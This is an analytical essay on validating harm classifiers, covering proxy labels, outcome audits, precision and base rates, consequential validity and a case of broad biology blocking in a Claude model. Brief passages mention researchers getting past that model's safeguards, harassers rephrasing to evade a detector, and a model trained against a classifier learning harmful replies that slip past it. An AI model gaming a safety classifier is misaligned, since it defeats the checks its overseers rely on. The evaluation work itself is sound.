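1. Name the outcome that the policy exists to prevent. For harassment, this might be that someone fears for their safety or leaves the platform because of how another user treats them.
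2. List observable stand-ins for that outcome, such as reports, blocks and survey answers, and write down whom each one leaves out.
3. Link the scores to what happened later, and keep the scores hidden from the people who record the outcomes.
4. Check a random sample of the messages that the classifier passed, as well as those it flagged.
5. Compare alternative definitions of the label, to see which messages each one would lead a classifier to flag.

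Researchers rarely take the third step. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of fairness, privacy, trust and similar qualities in AI systems from 257 papers. They found no case of anyone tracing a measurement of one component, such as a model's output, to harm that users experienced. Their search ended in early 2024, so it missed newer work. They recommend separating measures of hazards, which are conditions that could lead to harm, from measures of harm itself. Under that distinction, a harassment score is at best a measure of a hazard until someone links it to harm that recipients experienced.

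### When cost stood in for need

The best-known case of a bad label is a health-care model that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) identified the problem in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. The model used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs the following year. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for a programme of extra care, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

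Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Black and white patients with the same score had roughly the same costs, the outcome that the model predicted, so an auditor who compared the scores only with costs would have found almost nothing wrong. In the top 5 percent of scores, for example, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

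Among patients with the same score, however, Black patients were sicker than white patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses is an imperfect measure of health, because people who see doctors less often receive fewer diagnoses. But blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed worse health among Black patients.

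The gap comes from using cost as the label. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to getting care and to how doctors treat Black patients as reasons for the difference. Better predictions of cost would not have changed either of these.

To test the effect of the label directly, they trained three new models in the same way on the same patients. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic illnesses that would flare up. Each model also predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well. The top 3 percent of patients accounted for 16.5 percent of all costs when ranked by predicted cost, and 12.1 percent when ranked by predicted illness. But Black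 patients made up 14.1 percent of that top group with the cost label and 26.7 percent with the illness label. Models trained on different labels can therefore perform similarly overall and still select quite different people.

The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who get extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it. The simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which would not be available to any model in advance, so the figure is a better measure of the size of the problem than of what a new label would achieve.

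Human review did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have made the share 18.3 percent, and picking those predicted to have the most illnesses in each band would have made it 26.9 percent. A platform that relies on moderators to catch its classifier's mistakes should expect a similar limit, because moderators mostly see what the classifier sends them.

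*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional check of construct or predictive validity would have cleared the model in this case, because cost is a reliable and well-measured quantity. That is true of a check that takes cost as the outcome, but not of one that first names what the programme is meant to address, patients' need for care, and then looks for evidence of that need from outside the model. This is why the order of the five steps matters.

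The harassment team can run the same experiment. It could label one set of messages in three ways: whether the recipient reported the message, whether experts found a violation, and whether the recipient later said in a survey that they had felt unsafe. It would train the same kind of model on each label, have each model flag the same number of new messages, and compare the flagged messages by tone, dialect and type of threat. If the model trained on reports flags far fewer polite threats than the other two, reports are a poor label, however accurately the model predicts them. The experiment may not need much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applied a method for comparing labels to the health-cost case and found that 1,024 patients, 3 percent of those available, were enough to identify the least biased of the three outcomes.

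### When online signs stood in for a diagnosis

Obermeyer and colleagues had a good measure of the real outcome for every patient. Researchers who try to detect mental illness from social media usually don't, so they train classifiers on people who show a public sign of it. *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019) tested how well three such signs stand in for a diagnosis of schizophrenia.

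The first sign was following the Twitter account of a schizophrenia support organisation (861 users). The second was publicly stating that one had the diagnosis (412 users). For the third, psychiatrists read a sample of such users' posts and kept the 153 users whose statements seemed genuine. The researchers trained one classifier on each group, with similar Twitter users for comparison. They trained a fourth on healthy volunteers and on people recruited through psychiatric departments, whom clinicians had interviewed and diagnosed. They then tested how well all four classifiers distinguished 20 other diagnosed patients from 9 other healthy volunteers.

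The table gives AUROC, the chance that a person with the label scores higher than one without it. The middle column comes from testing each classifier on held-out parts of its own data.

| Label used in training | On its own kind of data | On diagnosed patients |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a support organisation | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| States a diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| States a diagnosis that psychiatrists find genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 |
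| Has a clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The classifier with the best score on its own data had the worst score on patients. It scored 0.20, well below guessing, and identified only 2 of the 20 patients while flagging 5 of the 9 healthy volunteers. The words it had learned to associate with schizophrenia included "mental health", "illness" and "stigma". People who follow a support organisation, including relatives, doctors and campaigners, write about these things, but the diagnosed patients seldom did. The classifier trained on psychiatrist-checked statements missed one patient who posted mostly about travel and hobbies.

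The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the test included only 29 people, so the results are imprecise. By a standard approximation, the third classifier's true AUROC could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.7. Second, 99 percent of the posts from patients and volunteers came from Facebook, while the three stand-in classifiers had trained on Twitter. Some of their failure may therefore come from the change of platform, which the fourth classifier didn't face. Ernala and colleagues argue that the language on the two platforms was equivalent, citing similarity scores of 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for volunteers. That isn't very reassuring, since a related measure put the similarity between the support organisation's followers and the patients at 0.91, and the classifier trained on those followers failed completely.

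Still, the words the classifiers relied on suggest that the labels caused much of the problem. A developer who uses posts from a support forum as examples of self-harm risk will probably run into the same problem. The classifier may become very good at recognising people who talk openly about self-harm but miss people at risk who say little.

### Testing whether a score predicts the wrong outcome

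An auditor who has outcome data can also check whether the score predicts something it shouldn't. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposed a statistical test for this. It compares how well the score predicts its intended outcome with how well it predicts an "impermissible" one, such as a person's race. A valid score may predict the impermissible outcome to some extent, because the two outcomes can be correlated, but it should predict the intended one better.

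For the harassment classifier, the intended outcome might be that the recipient later reported feeling unsafe, and the impermissible outcome might be that the writer used a particular dialect.

1. Set aside some messages and use them to convert the score into two probabilities, one for each outcome. This is called calibration.
2. For every other message, calculate a loss for each outcome, which is small if the probability was close to what happened. With log loss, a probability *p* for the thing that did happen gives a loss of −ln *p*.
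3. Subtract the loss for the intended outcome from the loss for the impermissible one.
4. Test whether these differences tend to be above zero.

Suppose a recipient felt unsafe and the writer used the dialect, and the calibrated probabilities of these outcomes were 0.9 and 0.6, respectively. The losses are 0.11 and 0.51, so for this message the score predicted the intended outcome, that the recipient felt unsafe, better than it predicted the use of dialect. If there are several acceptable outcomes, the test ranks the losses for each case and checks whether the impermissible outcome tends to have the highest loss.

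The null hypothesis is that the score is no better at predicting the intended outcome. Rejecting it is evidence of discriminant validity, but failing to reject it is inconclusive because the score may be at fault or the sample may be too small.

Coston applied the test to a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission-test scores and earlier grades. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was the best-predicted outcome for only 2.4 percent of students, but not for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91 percent.

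That 91 percent is less striking than it looks, because 93 percent of the students were white. After calibration, a score that contained no information would give every student a 93 percent chance of being white and about a 50 percent chance of above-median grades. A white student's loss would then be 0.07 for race and 0.69 for first-year grades, so race would seem better predicted than first-year grades for 93 percent of students. Coston says that calibrating separately for each outcome prevents such effects, but calibration only makes the probabilities match each outcome's frequency, and a common outcome is still easier to guess than an evenly split one. The worry about race is still justified, because AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common an outcome is, was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades.

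With harm classifiers, this problem makes the test too easy to pass. If 2 percent of messages make recipients feel unsafe and 30 percent are in the dialect, a score unrelated to either has an average loss of about 0.10 for the harm and 0.61 for the dialect, so it would pass easily. A score that followed the dialect fairly closely and had no relation to the harm would also pass easily. The harassment team can avoid this by testing on a set in which half the messages caused harm, half are in the dialect, and neither predicts the other. A score unrelated to either then has the same expected loss for both. The team should also report AUROC for each.

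Coston notes that a model could pass the test even if the outcome it is meant to predict is a poor proxy for what we want to measure. For example, COMPAS, the risk score that American courts use, might predict arrests better than it predicts race, but arrests would still be a doubtful measure of crime.

### Checking the messages that nobody flagged

Coston's COMPAS data also lacked outcomes for defendants who stayed in jail, since only those the courts released could reoffend. Courts nevertheless use the scores on everyone. Platforms create a similar gap when they investigate only the messages their classifier flags.

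Suppose the harassment classifier scores 100,000 messages and flags 1,000. The team investigates all 1,000, which includes contacting recipients, and confirms that 700 were harmful. Precision is 70 percent, but the team doesn't yet know how much harm the classifier missed. To estimate this, it draws 990 messages at random from the 99,000 that the classifier passed, investigates them the same way, and finds that 10 were harmful.

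Ten out of 990 sounds like very little. But the team sampled one passed message in every hundred, so each of those ten represents about 100, and the classifier probably missed around 1,000 harmful messages. Its estimated recall is

700 / (700 + 1,000) = 41 percent.

If the team did not weight the sample, its estimate of recall would be very different. The classifier had flagged 700 of the 710 harmful messages the team found, so recall would appear to be 99 percent.

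The estimate of 41 percent is rough because it depends on just ten messages. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of harm among passed messages runs from about 0.55 to 1.85 percent, which puts recall between 28 and 56 percent. Investigators' mistakes also affect the estimate, which would rise to 50 percent if three of the ten messages turned out to be harmless. A second person should therefore check every sampled message judged harmful and some of those judged harmless.

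The investigators shouldn't know which messages the classifier flagged, or they may look harder for harm in those. They also need a random sample, because if they investigate only the passed messages that someone reported, they will again leave out people too frightened to report. The team can sample more heavily where it expects to find harm, for example among messages whose recipients blocked the sender, as long as it still samples the rest and weights each group by its size.

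### Outcomes for three kinds of harm

No single outcome works for every policy. The table lists the main candidates for harassment, self-harm and dangerous technical help, such as instructions for making a weapon.

| Harm | Outcome | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Reports from targets | Frightened people stay silent, and organised groups file false reports |
| Harassment | Reversed appeals | Only people whose messages the platform acted on can appeal, and many don't bother |
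| Self-harm | Clinical assessment | It covers only people who agree to one, and it describes a person, while the classifier scores a message |
| Self-harm | Hospital visits and deaths | They are rare, come late and have many causes besides the conversation |
| Dangerous technical help | Known incidents | There are so few that having none says little |
| Dangerous technical help | Controlled studies of assistance | Volunteers doing safe tasks differ from determined attackers |

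Reports can reveal messages that the classifier missed, and appeals can reveal false alarms, but neither alone shows how often these errors occur. If the share of appeals that succeed falls from 30 to 15 percent, the classifier may have improved, or the platform may have made its appeals process harder to use.

Incidents are of little use for checking labels on dangerous technical help. If one conversation in ten million would lead to an attack without the classifier, a platform with a million conversations would very probably see no attacks whether the classifier worked or not. A controlled study can provide evidence sooner. Researchers could choose a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills and randomly assign volunteers to three groups. One group would get the kind of answers that the classifier flags, another would get the kind it passes, and the third would get only a web search.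 If the classifier works, the first group should do better than the third and the second group should not. This design tests whether flagged answers actually help people, which researchers can't establish by reading the answers. But a safe task may leave out the hardest parts of a real attack, and volunteers may fail in an afternoon at something that a person could do with months to work on it.

For self-harm, the word "clinical" can describe several kinds of evidence. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) present what they call a clinical measurement of three now-superseded OpenAI models, GPT-4o and two later ones. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations for a user in distress, and each model responded to each one five times, giving 2,100 replies. Average empathy scores hardly differed between the models. The score for detecting a crisis rose from 8.41 out of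 10 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini, while the score for avoiding harmful advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28.

A language model produced all of these scores, using a rubric based on clinical concepts, on a platform that the first author's company runs. No clinician rated the replies, and no patient took part. The scripted user also said the same things whatever the model replied. The study may well be right about how the models differ, but its scores are another proxy for harm. A self-harm classifier's agreement with them would be convergent evidence from another language model. Criterion evidence would need something like the diagnostic interviews that Ernala and colleagues' patients had.

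The study does show why an outcome audit should record *when* the classifier raised a flag. In one conversation, a 17-year-old described a history of self-harm. GPT-4o's average score for detecting the crisis was 6.76 over the whole conversation, which seems mediocre but tolerable. It was only 3.6 in the second and third exchanges, soon after the disclosure began. Most evaluations would count a self-harm classifier as correct even if it flagged a conversation only at the end, when it might be too late to help.

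### Chains of stand-ins

Published safety evaluations are usually less directly connected to harm than any outcome in the table. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and described a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure. Developers first turn an idea such as safety into a set of prompts, then reduce the model's replies to scores. Either step can lose the connection with harm. Only 38 percent of the benchmarks grounded their definitions or proxies in an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. In 79 percent, the main result was the share of replies that passed or failed, which counts a mild insult the same as a death threat.

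For this reason, a better score doesn't imply a proportional fall in harm. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a drop in a toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 doesn't necessarily halve users' exposure to harm. On the harassment platform, the average score might halve because people swear less about blenders, while the number of threats stays the same. The team would have to compare outcomes at several scores to learn how much harm a change in score represents. If 5 percent of recipients felt unsafe after messages that scored about 0.4, and 60 percent did after those that scored about 0.8, then doubling the score from 0.4 to 0.8 corresponds to twelve times the risk.

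Yu and colleagues also try to estimate potential harm to people, by testing chatbots on invented scenarios about American teenagers' mental health. They multiply the shortfall in each model's replies by estimates of how many teenagers ask for such advice, how often, which chatbot they use and how severe the problem is. For scenarios involving suicide attempts that cause injury, the estimated burden of potential harm is about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Claude Sonnet 5, even though both models gave inadequate replies at the same rate, 12.5 percent. Most of the difference comes from assuming that 59 percent of these teenagers use ChatGPT and 3 percent use Claude.

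That calculation is useful for deciding where to look first, since a fault in a popular product reaches more people. It can't validate a classifier, because it includes no observations of what happened to teenagers. The paper makes this clear by calling the results estimates of potential exposure, but readers who see only a figure for "burden" could easily take it for a count of harm.

### Rules about conduct, and harm that never happened

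Some policies, including the harassment policy, forbid conduct whether or not it hurts anyone. A threat violates the harassment policy even if the recipient laughs it off or never opens the message. The absence of distress therefore doesn't show that a flag was wrong, and expert labels remain the standard for judging the classifier's individual decisions.

Outcomes still help with such a policy, because they lead the team to messages it would otherwise never have read. When a message that the classifier passed has harmed its recipient, the experts should decide whether the message violates the policy. If it does, the classifier missed a violation, and any label that called the message harmless needs correcting. If it doesn't, the classifier was right and the policy may have a gap. For example, fifty friendly invitations from the same stranger could drive someone off the platform, even though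 none of them is threatening or degrading. The team should take that case to the people who write the policy, because labelling the invitations as harassment would hide the gap.

Prevented harm is a harder problem, because effective enforcement removes the evidence that it was needed. Suppose the platform hides all 1,000 flagged messages before anyone reads them. A survey of the intended recipients would find no distress from those messages, so the classifier would appear to have flagged 1,000 harmless ones. Obermeyer and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem, since extra care might have improved the health of the highest-scoring patients and made their scores look too high. They ran several checks and ruled out a large effect.

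The harassment team can avoid much of the problem by scoring messages sent before the classifier went into use, since nobody prevented their effects. It can also run a new version silently alongside the current one. Messages that only the new version flags would reach their recipients anyway, so the team can follow up on them without exposing anyone to extra risk. Deliberately delivering flagged threats to see what happens would be indefensible. How hiding messages affects the people involved is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

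For defendants who stayed in jail, Coston suggests statistical methods that estimate the missing outcomes from those of similar people. A platform could do the same for hidden messages, but it would have to assume that they would have had similar effects to delivered messages with similar recorded features. That assumption is doubtful for threats, because the classifier hid some of them for wording that the recorded features may not capture.

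These methods are of little use for a classifier of dangerous technical help, because there were few or no incidents even before the classifier was in use. A developer has to rely instead on controlled studies and on experts' judgments about what an answer would enable someone to do. It should claim only that the classifier detects content experts consider dangerous, not that it prevents attacks.

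## Weighing the consequences of using the scores

A false alarm harms the sender little when a flag only sends the message to a moderator, but a lot when the platform hides the message without a moderator seeing it. So after testing what the score measures, the auditor still has to judge what happens when the platform acts on it. Consequential validity concerns these effects of using the scores, and testing theorists have argued for decades about whether they belong in a judgment of validity.

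### The dispute over consequential validity

Messick and Shepard hold that the effects of using a test bear on its validity. Messick reasoned that people act on scores because of what they think the scores mean, so an unexpected effect may reveal that they misunderstood the scores. Shepard argues that since a test's purpose shapes its design, it must also shape any judgment of whether the test works. For example, a test for placing pupils in classes has to be most precise near the cut-off score, while a test for comparing countries should cover what all of them teach.

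Shepard's main legal example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that used intelligence tests to choose people for higher-level jobs. The tests disadvantaged Black applicants, and the company had no evidence that the results were related to job performance. The tests may have measured intelligence well, but the company needed a measure of fitness for the job. She adds that courts and the public learned the word "valid" from testing experts and now take it to mean that a test is adequate for its purpose. Experts would therefore mislead them if they adopted a narrower meaning without saying so.

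Popham and Cizek agree that effects matter but want to judge them separately. Newton and Shaw (2016), in *Disagreement over the best way to use the word ‘validity’*, quote Popham's warning that a marriage of validity and social consequences "will not be symbiotic, it will be septic". Popham (2008) later defined validity, in *A Misunderstood Grail*, as the accuracy of an inference drawn from a score. Under that definition, if a school reads a score accurately and then makes a terrible decision, the inference is still valid.

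Cizek makes the fullest argument for separation in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*. He distinguishes what a score means from whether anyone should use it for a given purpose, and argues that evidence about one can't make up for missing evidence about the other. If a compulsory biology exam persuades more pupils to stay in school, that doesn't show that it matches the biology curriculum, and even an exact match wouldn't show that schools should refuse diplomas to pupils who fail. He also points out that nobody has produced the single overall judgment that Messick asked for. Shepard replies that Cizek is looking for it in one publication, when the evidence comes from long programmes of research, such as the work on using the SAT for college admissions.

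For harm classifiers, Shepard's definition is more convincing. The harassment policy exists to settle what the platform may remove, so the construct already includes the intended use. But Cizek's separation of a score's meaning from its use suits the way companies buy and sell classifiers. A vendor can test whether its score tracks threats, and often doesn't know what its customers will do with a flag.

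The two views lead to different reports if an audit finds that the score tracks threats and degradation well but most of the messages it flags are harmless.

| | Effects are part of validity | Effects are a separate judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The score is valid for choosing messages to review, but not for hiding them | The score is a valid measure of harassment, but hiding messages because of it is unjustified |
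| The platform starts suspending accounts | The auditor reopens the validity judgment | The measurement finding stands, and the auditor judges the new use |
| Who answers for it | Whoever claims that the score is valid for that use | The vendor for the measurement, the platform for the use |

Both reports lead to the same advice for the platform. However, someone could quote only the first half of the right-hand report's conclusion in a sales brochure. A sensible compromise is to report the two findings under separate headings, as Cizek would, and to call the classifier valid only for a named use.

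### When a bad effect counts against the measure

Messick counted a bad effect against validity only when it stemmed from something missing from the measure or something irrelevant in it. He considered the bad effects of an accurate measurement a problem of social policy. His critics sometimes suggest that he held a broader view, in which any bad effect makes a use invalid.

Suppose three people leave the harassment platform. The first leaves because the platform keeps hiding his threats. The classifier was right about the threats, so his departure doesn't count against the classifier, though someone might still think the policy too harsh. The second leaves because the classifier keeps flagging her dialect, which is irrelevant to harassment. The third leaves after receiving a series of polite threats that the classifier missed because it had never learned to recognise them. The second and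 third departures count against both the classifier's validity and the platform.

Cizek accepts a version of this. He describes an experiment in which men and women packed golf balls from an assembly line very close to them. The men did worse because they had longer arms and too little room. Their poor results showed that the test of packing speed also measured arm length. Cizek regards such cases as rare, but they are the ones Messick cared about most, so the two differ less in practice than in their definitions.

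OpenAI's classifier for images of child sexual abuse, released in November 2026, may be a serious real case. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report that its main signal flagged about 61.3 percent of the abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups. If the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. All these images fit the definition of the harm, so the gap counts against the measure on Messick's test. The cause of the gap is unknown. Rodriguez and colleagues add that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, so the tags are a rough guide to what the classifier misses.

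Other detectors of child sexual abuse images combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, so the developer doesn't have to train on illegal material. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that they can miss abuse when the child's face isn't visible or the nudity isn't explicit. Any resulting harm is easier to trace because it comes directly from content the measure leaves out.

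### How a good classifier can be wrong about most of its flags

A classifier's precision depends on how common the harm is (the base rate). Suppose 1 in 1,000 messages on the platform is harassment. The classifier catches 90 percent of harassing messages (its sensitivity, or recall) and flags 1 percent of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). Out of 100,000 messages, 100 are harassing, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless messages. Only 90 of its 1,089 flags are correct, a precision of about 8 percent.

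In general, if *p* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f].

The table keeps the classifier the same and changes only the base rate.

| Share of messages that are harassing | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

Test sets enriched with harmful examples resemble the top rows, while live traffic usually resembles the bottom rows. This classifier would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09 percent, roughly a tenth of its current rate, for half its flags to be correct at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000.

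Developers therefore distinguish offline precision, measured on a fixed set of labelled items, from online precision, measured on live traffic. OpenAI's (2026) model card for its image classifier covers offline and online evaluation separately and includes a section on understanding online precision. A customer who planned staffing using the precision from a balanced offline test could end up with far too few reviewers.

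OpenAI also compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48 percent fewer images while finding about the same number of abusive ones, and that its flags would be about twice as likely to be correct. The second estimate follows from the first, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52 percent as many flags makes each flag 1/0.52, or about 1.9, times as likely to be correct. The improvement is substantial, but it could be a rise in precision from 2 to 4 percent or from 40 to 77 percent, and these would justify very different uses of the scores.

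The early partners' results vary for similar reasons. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72 percent of high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures don't show that the classifier works better at fal, because the companies have different users, "high-confidence" implies a stricter threshold, and a ban is a different outcome from a reviewer's confirmation. A third partner, SafetyKit, reported that the classifier detected 90 percent of cases involving drawings or animations. This figure is recall, which doesn't measure how many flags were wrong.

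Other tools on the same platform can also change online precision. Rodriguez and colleagues explain that platforms pair such classifiers with hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. If a platform removes the matches first, abuse will probably be rarer among the images that remain, and the classifier's precision will drop.

### Choosing a threshold for each action

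Even 8 percent precision may be adequate for human review. Moderators who read the flagged messages find one violation in about every 12, compared with one in every 1,000 if they read messages at random. But if the platform hid the flagged messages automatically, it would hide 999 innocent messages to stop 90 harassing ones.

Hiding a message without human review assumes that it violates the policy, which is a stronger claim than the one needed to send it to a moderator, that it is worth a look. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, an account of the argument-based approach to validity, holds that more ambitious claims need more support, and that anyone evaluating a use of scores has to evaluate its consequences. On this approach, evidence that justifies sending a message for review can easily be too weak to justify hiding it.

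The team can raise the threshold for the more drastic action. Suppose the classifier gives these results on the same 100,000 messages.

| Threshold | Violations flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.8 | 70 | 70 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 2 | 95% |

The team should compare thresholds by how many more violations are stopped and how many more harmless messages are hidden at each step down. Lowering the threshold for hiding from 0.95 to 0.8 stops 30 more violations and hides 68 more harmless messages, or about 2.3 for each violation. Lowering it again to 0.5 stops 20 more violations and hides 929 more harmless messages, or about 46 for each violation. The second step makes sense only if the team thinks that letting one violation through is worse than wrongly hiding 46 messages, which is a value judgment that arithmetic can't settle.

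The platform could hide messages that score above 0.95 and have moderators read those between 0.5 and 0.95. The moderators would then read 1,047 messages, 50 of which are violations. Moderators who find that 95 percent of flags are false may start approving every flagged message. The team can check for this by adding known violations to the queue.

Some classifiers come with a threshold already chosen. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free moderation model that returns both a yes-or-no flag and a score for each category of harm. A developer who uses only the flag accepts a trade-off between misses and false alarms chosen by someone who didn't know what the flag would trigger. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that OpenAI gives organisations access to its abuse-image classifier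 only if they have a way to review flagged content and report it to the US clearinghouse for such cases.

Acting on a flag, even a correct one, is justified only if it does some good. Shepard recounts Kane's example of a college that uses an algebra test to send weaker students to a remedial course and stronger ones straight to calculus. The college has to show that the remedial course helps the weaker students and that the stronger ones wouldn't benefit from it just as much. Similarly, if a self-harm classifier determines who sees a crisis-line number, its developer should find out whether the number helps the people flagged and whether showing it to everyone would be better.

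### Claude Fable 5 and biology

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. When a classifier flagged a query as biology, a less capable model answered instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Many people with ordinary questions about symptoms or lab results therefore didn't get the model they had chosen.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives several reasons. Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Harmful and beneficial work in biology can look alike. People who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Skilled attackers can exploit this by making a dangerous task look like ordinary research. Anthropic judged that a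 single misuse could be catastrophic, and that building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

Anthropic acknowledged that the block would frustrate legitimate users. But its post includes no count of complaints and no estimate of how many harmless requests the classifier blocked, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how much the decision affected those users. The broad block was also in use for less time than the dates suggest, because US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw the model on June 12, and it did not restore access until July 1 (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

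On August 7 Anthropic announced a revised classifier. Staff had rewritten its constitution, or rulebook, to specify in detail which benign uses are exempt. They consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger fallbacks in Fable 5, so professional researchers in those fields can't yet rely on it.

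The 85 percent figure is good evidence that ordinary users will be blocked less often, but almost no evidence about missed harm. Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 blocked requests was dangerous. Blocks would fall from 1,000 to about 150 whether or not the new classifier still blocked the dangerous one. The launch classifier blocked nearly everything in biology, so it can't have missed much, and a revision could at best keep the miss rate where it was. Anthropic reports verifying that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content (research that could serve good or bad ends), but gives no miss rate.

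To judge the revision, an outsider would need three results.

- The share of dangerous requests that each version misses, on a set written by experts that includes requests disguised as ordinary research. If the new version missed 6 of 300, its true miss rate would probably lie between 1 and 4 percent.
- A blind expert review of requests that the old version blocked and the new one allows. This can catch a gross error but not a rare one. If experts read 3,000 such requests and found nothing dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000.
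- An assessment of how much the missed answers would help an attacker. Six missed requests for textbook facts matter far less than one for a working production method.

Anthropic might reasonably keep the test requests secret, because publishing them would show attackers what to try. It could still publish the rates or let an outside body check them.

### Is a safety margin a validity failure?

Anthropic says the launch block included a wide safety margin of almost certainly benign requests. Whether that makes the classifier invalid depends on what a flag is taken to mean. If it means "this request is dangerous", nearly all flags in the margin are errors. If it means "this request isn't clearly safe enough for Fable 5 to answer", a flag on a benign request may be correct. The second claim is weaker, and Anthropic disclosed it, so the margin looks more like a choice about how to use the scores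 than a failure to measure harm.

That defence covers only the errors that Anthropic chose to make. Suppose experts sort 1,000 blocked biology requests and find 5 harmful, 95 dual-use, 500 in the intended margin and 400 that are clearly benign and outside it. The classifier's precision is 10 percent if only harmful and dual-use requests count as correct blocks, and 60 percent if requests in the margin count too. The remaining 400 requests were blocked by mistake, and disclosing the margin doesn't excuse those errors.

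In practice the two are connected. Anthropic says the revised classifier is better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, which implies that the launch margin was so wide partly because the earlier classifier couldn't distinguish them as well. Some of the 85 percent reduction may come from better discrimination and some from accepting a narrower margin. A developer should report them separately, because only accepting a narrower margin involves a new decision about risk.

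A wide safety margin can also prevent less harm than it appears to. In June, researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and regarded the behaviour as routine defensive work inside its safety margin for cybersecurity. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Wide margins do offer some protection, because a user who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only low-risk material. But Messick advised comparing any proposed use with its alternatives, and an attacker's alternative here was a weaker model that could find the same vulnerabilities.

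Anyone who reuses the flags also needs to know about the margin. A researcher who counted Fable 5's biology fallbacks in July to estimate how many people were seeking weapons would mostly have counted students and patients.

### How people and models adapt to a score

All the error rates so far rest on the assumption that people keep writing as they did before the platform acted on the scores, but they often don't. Shepard cites a large body of research showing that when test results carry high stakes, teachers spend more time on the tested subjects and on exercises that imitate the test's format. Scores then rise more than pupils' knowledge does, so the same score indicates less knowledge than it did before. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

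Harassers can adapt in the same way. The 1,000 messages used earlier included 90 rude attacks, 10 polite threats and 30 rude complaints about products, and the rudeness detector flagged all 120 rude messages. Suppose the platform starts hiding flagged messages, and harassers learn to phrase 60 of the rude attacks politely. The detector then flags only 60 messages. The platform's staff might report to management that harassment has halved, although there are still 100 attacks and the detector's recall has fallen from 90 to 30 percent.

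Users who post harmless content also change their behavior. Someone whose request for help was hidden because it quoted an abusive message may not ask again, and the false alarm then stops appearing in the statistics even though no one has fixed its cause.

AI models can adapt much faster when developers use a harm classifier's score as a training reward. The model produces many replies, the classifier scores them, and training makes the kinds that score low for harm more likely. Suppose that before training, 50 percent of a chatbot's replies to dangerous requests are refusals, 45 percent are harmful replies that the classifier flags, and 5 percent are harmful replies that it misses, perhaps because they open with an apology. The classifier therefore catches 90 percent of the harmful replies.

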